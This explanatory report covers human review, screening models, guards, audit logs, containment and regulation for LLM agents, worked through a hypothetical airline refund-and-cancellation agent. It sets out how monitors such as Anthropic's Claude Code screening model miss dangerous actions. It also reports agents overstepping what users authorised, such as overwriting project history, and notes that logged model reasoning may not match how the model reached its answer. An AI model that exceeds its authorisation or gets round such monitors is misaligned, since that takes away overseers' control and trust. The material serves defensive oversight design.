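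Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An airline choosing between agents should compare the share of cases that need review as well as accuracy.

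The only support for rotating reviewers is indirect and comes from Anthropic's experiment, where testers' performance declined over long sessions. Even if rotation had kept every tester as alert as at the start, the catch rate would have been only about 17%. The airline can rotate its reviewers cheaply, but should not expect rotation to fix a checkpoint that performs badly in the first hour.

If two reviewers each independently catch 70% of errors, together they would catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. For the airline's cancellations, the second review would save 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.7 × $300, or $2.52. It would cost $2, or $2.96 including wrongful refusals, so it is worth having only for expensive tickets.

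Two people who read the same request are also likely to miss the same things. Some of the violations in Hossain and colleagues' study depended on a chain of earlier steps, and reviewers approved seven out of 30 of these with each of the two most informative displays. The second reviewer would do better to start from the customer's messages, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

IMDA recommends training reviewers in the agent's common failures, checking that they have the expertise to judge its actions, and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions, but it gives no measurements of how well these measures work. The airline can measure the effect of each change by introducing it to half of its reviewers first and comparing the share of planted errors that each half catches.

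### A model that screens requests first

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and found no product that used it. In August, Anthropic made a version of it the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Fixed rules first let through safe operations, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A model then checks the remaining actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user has not authorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

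The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Its miss rate varies widely between tests.

| Test of the screening model | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| The commands planted in the testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
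| Apollo Research's invented attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Ambiguous permission requests in software operations | 128 | 81% |

The first four figures come from Anthropic, and the tests used different versions of the system. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The last figure, 81%, comes from an independent stress test that Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand. Many of the actions in that test were file edits, which the screening model never checks. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% does not apply to everyday use, but it shows how much the miss rate depends on the cases tested.

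Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the screening model. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. That rate depends on what the screening model reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results of its tool calls, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can persuade the screening model to approve an action. Including them made the screening less accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models as overseers and found that a detailed account of the agent's work cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to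 60%. In a batch with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the detailed account is better only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A screening model at the airline could similarly take the customer's "Can you sort this out?" as a request to cancel.

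How much screening helps depends on how the airline combines it with human review. Suppose the screening model catches 89% of wrong cancellations and reviewers catch 70%.

| Arrangement | Wrong cancellations stopped |
|---|---|
| Reviewers decide only on what the model flags | 0.89 × 0.70 = 62% |
| Reviewers decide on everything, without the model | 70% |
| The model's flags block, and nobody reviews the rest | 89% |
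| The model's flags block, and reviewers decide on the rest | 1 − 0.11 × 0.30 = 97% |

The first arrangement gives reviewers fewer requests but stops the fewest errors, because a wrong cancellation has two chances to get through. The 97% figure depends on people and the model missing different errors, but in Anthropic's experiment they often missed the same ones. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the model missed, while at their average refusal rate they would have refused about 16. Adding the testers to the model would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

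These rates are for dangerous coding commands, so the airline should also test the screening model on the planted cancellations it sends to reviewers. The policy also sets a floor of hold for cancellations, so the model could replace reviewers for cheap tickets only if the policy's owner lowered the floor for those tickets.

### Whether approval of single actions can scale

Claude Code asks some developers to approve hundreds of commands a day, and Anthropic concluded that the average user's approval was no safer than a model's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that oversight has to take place while the agent works. Adding more approval prompts in response tires reviewers. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turned the user into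 "more of a maintainer of AI".

Defenders of checkpoints reply that they need to cover only a few actions. IMDA asks for approval only at significant points, such as irreversible payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says its screening model does not replace careful review there. The airline holds 200 cancellations and 100 refunds for review each day, out of about 2,000 actions that change something. At three minutes each, these reviews take 15 hours a day. A few employees can manage that, and a fare threshold would reduce the time.

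The reply holds only if the serious errors fall among those few actions. In Magentic-UI, the wrong aquarium price came from a step that nobody would have chosen as a checkpoint. The airline can test this by rechecking its random sample of baggage changes and automatically sent emails, which reviewers never see. If the sample contains errors as costly as a wrong cancellation, the airline has to move its checkpoints or write new guards.

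## Keeping the controls in force after release

The guards' precision, the error rates and the reviewers' catch rate were all measured with one model, five tools, one group of customers and one version of the policy. Any of these conditions can change after release. The airline has to know which results depend on which conditions, or after a small update it will repeat either every test or none of them.

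### Changes that invalidate earlier tests

The second Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, sets out research priorities in AI safety. In its companion report on managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask model developers to announce material changes, such as a capability upgrade, and deployers to verify an agent's identity and credentials again whenever the agent or its model changes. The airline also has to recheck its own controls.

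| Change | Catalogue entries | Guards | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Write an entry; look for harmful combinations with existing tools | Check whether the tool can cause an effect that R1 to R4 already govern | Choose a verdict; count the extra hours of review |
| Altered tool schema | Correct the arguments, side effects and limits | Repeat the cases on both sides of each limit | Correct the fields shown to reviewers; send waiting requests back |
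| New model version | Record the version | Repeat full runs, attack runs and the precision audit | Plant errors again; withdraw any relaxed approval |
| Revised policy | Correct the limits, verdicts and owner's decisions | Translate the changed clauses; replay recent calls under both versions | Brief the reviewers; recheck waiting requests |
| New user group | Check the preconditions, the data and the law that applies | Run new customer scripts and count false blocks | Estimate the error rate again; check that reviewers know these cases |

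Adding a tool can create a way around an existing rule. If the airline adds a tool that issues travel vouchers, the policy's owner has to decide whether vouchers count towards R2.

An altered schema can do the same while every old test still passes. Suppose the payment supplier adds an optional currency argument. The agent can now request a refund of 480 pounds, and the guard for R2 compares 480 with a limit in dollars. If the guard refuses any argument not listed in the catalogue, such a call cannot run until somebody updates the entry.

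A new model does not change the verdict on any given call, so the cases for R1 and R2 still hold. It does change which calls the agent proposes, and therefore the share of errors left for reviewers. A provider can update a hosted model without telling its customers, so the airline should specify a dated model version and switch to another only after repeating the runs.

New users bring cases the rules were not written for. If travel agencies start using the agent, the restriction to a customer's own bookings will block most of their requests, and R2 will treat an agency with 60 clients as one customer.

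### The contract and the software behind it

The airline would have fewer tests to repeat if its catalogue separated what each capability must do from the software that does it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes this separation. An agent requests a capability by a stable name, and a control layer chooses among the models, tools or services that can supply it. The layer first rejects suppliers that fail a fixed requirement, such as where data may be stored, and then ranks the rest by reliability, speed and cost. The paper reports no measurements, but the airline needs only a numbering scheme to adopt the idea.

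The contract for issuing a refund consists of its arguments, preconditions, postconditions, side effects, limits and means of undoing it. In version 2.1, the 2 can stand for this contract and the 1 for the software that fulfils it. If the airline moves to another payment company and the contract stays the same, the entry becomes 2.2. The cases for R2 still apply, and the airline tests only the connection, including time-outs and duplicate requests. If any part of the contract changes, the entry becomes 3.0 and the airline repeats all its refund tests. The contract can differ even when the argument names are identical, for example if the new company stores passengers' data in another country.

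The airline should publish each change to an entry as a new version with a start date and keep the old version unchanged, so that an investigator can find the limits that applied to a past refund. If a reviewer approves a refund under version 2 but version 3 takes effect before the refund runs, the program should send it back to the reviewer with the new terms.

### A log that can explain a decision

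If a customer asks in March why the airline cancelled a booking in October, an investigator can find the call, the verdict and the approver in the guard and checkpoint logs. The investigator also needs the versions of the model, its instructions and the catalogue entry in use at the time, and a list of what the agent had read before it proposed the cancellation.

When agents pass work to each other, the log has to show on whose behalf each one acted. *The Agent Operating System* points out that an ordinary log may contain every call without showing which actions followed from which delegation. The program can give each delegation an identifier and attach it to every resulting call, along with the identifier of the delegation above it.

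Bengio and colleagues would also log the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. But they cite Anthropic research that found such reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. An investigator can use the logged reasoning as a lead, but should rely on the calls and records for the facts.

A log of refunds and email addresses is a target for attackers, and someone who has made a mistake may want to alter it. The agent should have no access to the log. The program can store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that any later alteration breaks the chain of hashes. Somebody could still delete the newest entries unnoticed, so the program should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

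Customers can help find errors if they can see what the agent did. Shavit and colleagues proposed a ledger of actions for this purpose, which avoids the delay of approving each step. The airline could list the agent's actions on the customer's booking page, where a passenger would notice an unwanted cancellation while the seat was still free.

### Signals to watch

| Signal | Usual level | Possible causes of a change |
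|---|---|---|
| Cancellations blocked under R1 | 12 a day | Rise: a new model, more pressure from customers or a broken data field. Fall: a better model or a guard that is not running |
| Holds | 300 a day | Rise: reviewers have less time for each. Fall: a trigger no longer works |
| Actions missing from the catalogue | 0 | An undeclared tool or a stray credential |
| Refunds without a confirmation email after an hour | 0 | A fault in the mail system or the combined tool |
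| Wrong actions in the random sample | Depends on the action | New kinds of request or a changed model |

Daily counts vary by chance. If R1 blocks 12 cancellations on an average day and the blocks are independent, the count will be between 5 and 19 on about 97% of days. A count of 40 needs an explanation, but the cause may be ordinary, such as a storm. A count of zero is more worrying. Chance would produce one only about once in 160,000 days, so an update has probably disconnected the guard or renamed the tool it watches.

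The guard's log does not record actions that bypass the guard. To find them, a program has to compare the log with records that the agent cannot change, such as the payment company's statement, the database's history and the mail server's log. Any action that used the agent's credentials but has no matching verdict in the guard's log is a failure of the controls, even if it did no harm. Bengio and colleagues advise that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports.

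### When a control fails

Suppose this comparison turns up the refund of 480 pounds, which is worth well over $500.

1. **Suspend access.** The airline withdraws the refund tool's credential at the payment company and stops refunds that are still in the queue. The agent can continue to read bookings and change baggage. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which goes from slowing an agent's calls, through cutting off sensitive resources, to shutting it down for good. The stop control has to run on a system that the agent cannot reach.
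2. **Notify.** The head of refunds needs to know first, as owner of the capability, and then the reviewers, who take over refunds by hand. If personal data has leaked, the data protection manager decides whom else the airline must tell.
3. **Repair.** The programmer corrects the rule, then uses the logged versions to list every refund since the supplier's update. Staff check each one, because a customer found the fault by accident and others may have used it on purpose.
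4. **Retest.** The failed call joins the permanent list of test cases. The guard has to pass the whole list and a replay before the agent gets its credential back, and staff review every refund for the first weeks.

### Relaxing an approval on evidence

Bengio and colleagues propose that deployers relax approvals for agents that have proved reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base an agent's autonomy on performance data instead of setting a fixed level, and deployers should define the conditions for expanding or restricting what it may do alone. One of their examples is a scheme from Amazon Web Services that begins with mandatory human oversight and automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

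The principle doesn't specify how many successes are enough, so a deployer has to work out its own threshold. It is a collection of practices that companies and researchers recommend, and it includes no test of whether agents that earn their autonomy this way do less harm.

Suppose 80 of the airline's 200 daily cancellations are for bookings that cost $100 or less, and the airline wants to stop reviewing these after 300 correct ones. With no errors in 300 cancellations, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves at most 0.01 × 0.7 × $100 = $0.70 per review, but each review costs $2. A review would pay for itself only on bookings above about $286, so the $100 limit leaves a margin.

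The airline must choose the 300 cases in advance. If it restarted its count after each error, it would eventually relax the approval even for an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. Such an agent takes on average about 1,940 cancellations, or 24 days, to get 300 in a row right. The airline therefore draws 300 at random from four weeks of low-value proposals, and someone compares each with the customer's messages, which takes 15 hours in total. The sample contains the agent's original proposals, before any corrections by reviewers. If any of them is wrong, the airline finds the cause before drawing another sample.

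The relaxed approval then becomes a separate catalogue entry, whose floor depends on conditions that code can check:

```
floor for cancelling a booking of $100 or less:
    allow if  the model, rules and entry are the versions in the sample
          and fewer than 2 of the last 100 sampled cancellations were wrong
          and the expiry date has not passed
    hold otherwise
```

R1 still applies to every call, and a daily limit per customer stops an agent from cancelling ten cheap bookings in a row. When a condition fails, the program restores the review automatically. The airline then needs enough staff to handle 80 more reviews a day, which is four hours of work.

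A person rechecks a random 5% of the unreviewed cancellations, which is four a day. At this sampling rate, an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 wrong cancellations will have gone through by the time one appears in the sample, whatever the error rate. If the person catches only 70% of the errors in the sample, an average of 29 will have gone through by the time one is caught. Waiting for a second error doubles both figures. The time this takes depends on the error rate. If 5% of the cancellations are wrong, the agent makes four wrong ones a day, and the first appears in the sample after about five days.

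The rule requires two errors because one is weak evidence. An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of at least one error in 100 sampled cancellations, but only a 9% chance of two or more. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of two or more is 96%. A single serious error, such as cancelling a stranger's booking, should still restore the review at once.

The airline saves $152 a day by doing 76 fewer reviews. If the error rate is 1%, it loses up to about $53 a day to errors that reviewers would have caught.

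### What 300 correct cancellations cannot show

Suppose one low-value cancellation in 1,000 involves two passengers, only one of whom wants to cancel, and the agent always cancels both. There is a 74% chance that the 300 cases include no such booking. After the airline relaxes the approval, the fault will occur about once every 12 or 13 days, and an instance will appear in the 5% sample about once every 250 days on average. The airline should keep bookings with several passengers on hold and test them with scripts written for the purpose.

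The record also comes from a period when staff reviewed every cancellation. An attacker who wants to cancel other people's cheap bookings had little reason to try then, and has more once the reviews stop. A clean sample is no evidence of how the agent would handle a kind of attack that nobody had yet attempted. Nor is it evidence of how the agent would handle an airport strike or a new type of fare. Neither of these changes any version number, so the airline has to add such events to its conditions itself.

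### What the law requires

Customers and regulators cannot see most of these controls from outside, and the law does not yet require much of them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can do, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state.

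A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that doesn't make them high-risk. An agent that changes bookings probably isn't, while one that selected the airline's job applicants would be. Since the 2026 amendments, the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, are due to start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

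Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, and the Singapore Consensus is a scientific statement that binds nobody.

### Whether these duties fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote the Act for systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that its oversight duties fit agents badly.

- **Speed and legibility.** Article 14 assumes that a person can follow the system's behaviour as it happens. Agents can act faster than people can read, and may start further agents.
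- **Stopping.** An emergency stop works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, and an agent in a new situation may do harm that nobody foresaw.
- **Reversal.** Staff can return a system to a safe state only if one exists. After an irreversible action, it may not.
- **Division of duties.** Providers have to design oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to put them into practice. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks appear.
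- **Missing information.** The provider of an agent needs to know how the underlying model behaves, and the Act does not make model developers disclose enough detail.

They also note that close oversight is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

The objections about speed and stopping are weaker for an agent like the airline's. A guard that denies by default doesn't need a list of every harmful event, and a checkpoint before a refund makes reversal unnecessary. The agent's speed isn't a problem for either control, because the agent has to wait for both. The objections are stronger for an agent with a general shell, whose possible actions nobody can list. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers room to use a few checkpoints instead of constant supervision.

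The gap between providers and deployers is harder to close, because the airline decides who reviews refunds and how long they have. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which could include a human checkpoint, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty covers complex oversight arrangements.

Enforcement is also uncertain, because the Act relies mainly on providers to classify their own systems and requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

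### What a customer can ask for

A company that books its employees' travel through the airline can require more by contract than the law does. It can ask for the catalogue, the model version and date of the last attack runs, and the reviewers' catch rate with the number of planted errors it is based on. It can also ask to send its own forbidden calls to a test copy of the agent. This last check is the best of the four because its result does not depend on what the airline reports.

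Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, offer a way to grade this kind of evidence. Their model places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. It covers 40 engineering practices, such as limiting the length of a run and controlling actions with real effects. Each practice receives a rating from 0 to 3, and a separate factor reflects how strong the evidence for it is:

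credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence factor

The factor is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for most code, 0.85 for the developer's own runs and 1.00 for tests by an assessor. An approval step with a rating of 2 therefore earns 0.33 if the developer has only described it and 0.67 if an assessor has seen it work. The credits are weighted by how much harm a weakness could do and added up to a score out of 100, and an agent gets one stripe for every 12.5 points. Minimum requirements can limit an agent to fewer stripes than its score would give it. No agent gets more than two stripes until somebody has shown its safety behaviours in actual runs.

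For approvals, such a demonstration has to reach every tool with serious effects at least once, including under injected instructions the developer has not seen. Each scenario runs at least five times, and no action may go through without the approval the developer says it requires. A customer could put these terms straight into a contract.

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation, so none could exceed two stripes. Language models rated the evidence, and code turned the ratings into levels. Seventeen projects received one stripe and one received two. The levels of the other 12 remained undetermined because the judging models had not seen the necessary files.

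The most common weaknesses were in isolating the code that agents run (16 projects) and controlling actions with real effects (15). Six of the seven frameworks for building agents failed the safety requirements. Three of those six failed only because a safeguard they provide is off by default, such as human approval in LangChain's LangGraph. A customer who hears that an agent's framework "supports human approval" should ask whether the deployer has switched it on.

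The levels are not yet reliable enough for choosing an agent. When a second panel of models judged the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of files also changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same, which is no better than chance. Naik and colleagues set one safety threshold by their own judgement, and loosening it changed 13 of the 30 levels. They revised their rules after seeing the first results, have not validated the levels, and state that a level is not a certification.

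Their expiry rules would suit any test result a deployer shows to outsiders. A level applies only to the version the assessor examined and lapses with the next release. Ratings based on runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes, and anyone reusing a result after twelve months must repeat the assessment.
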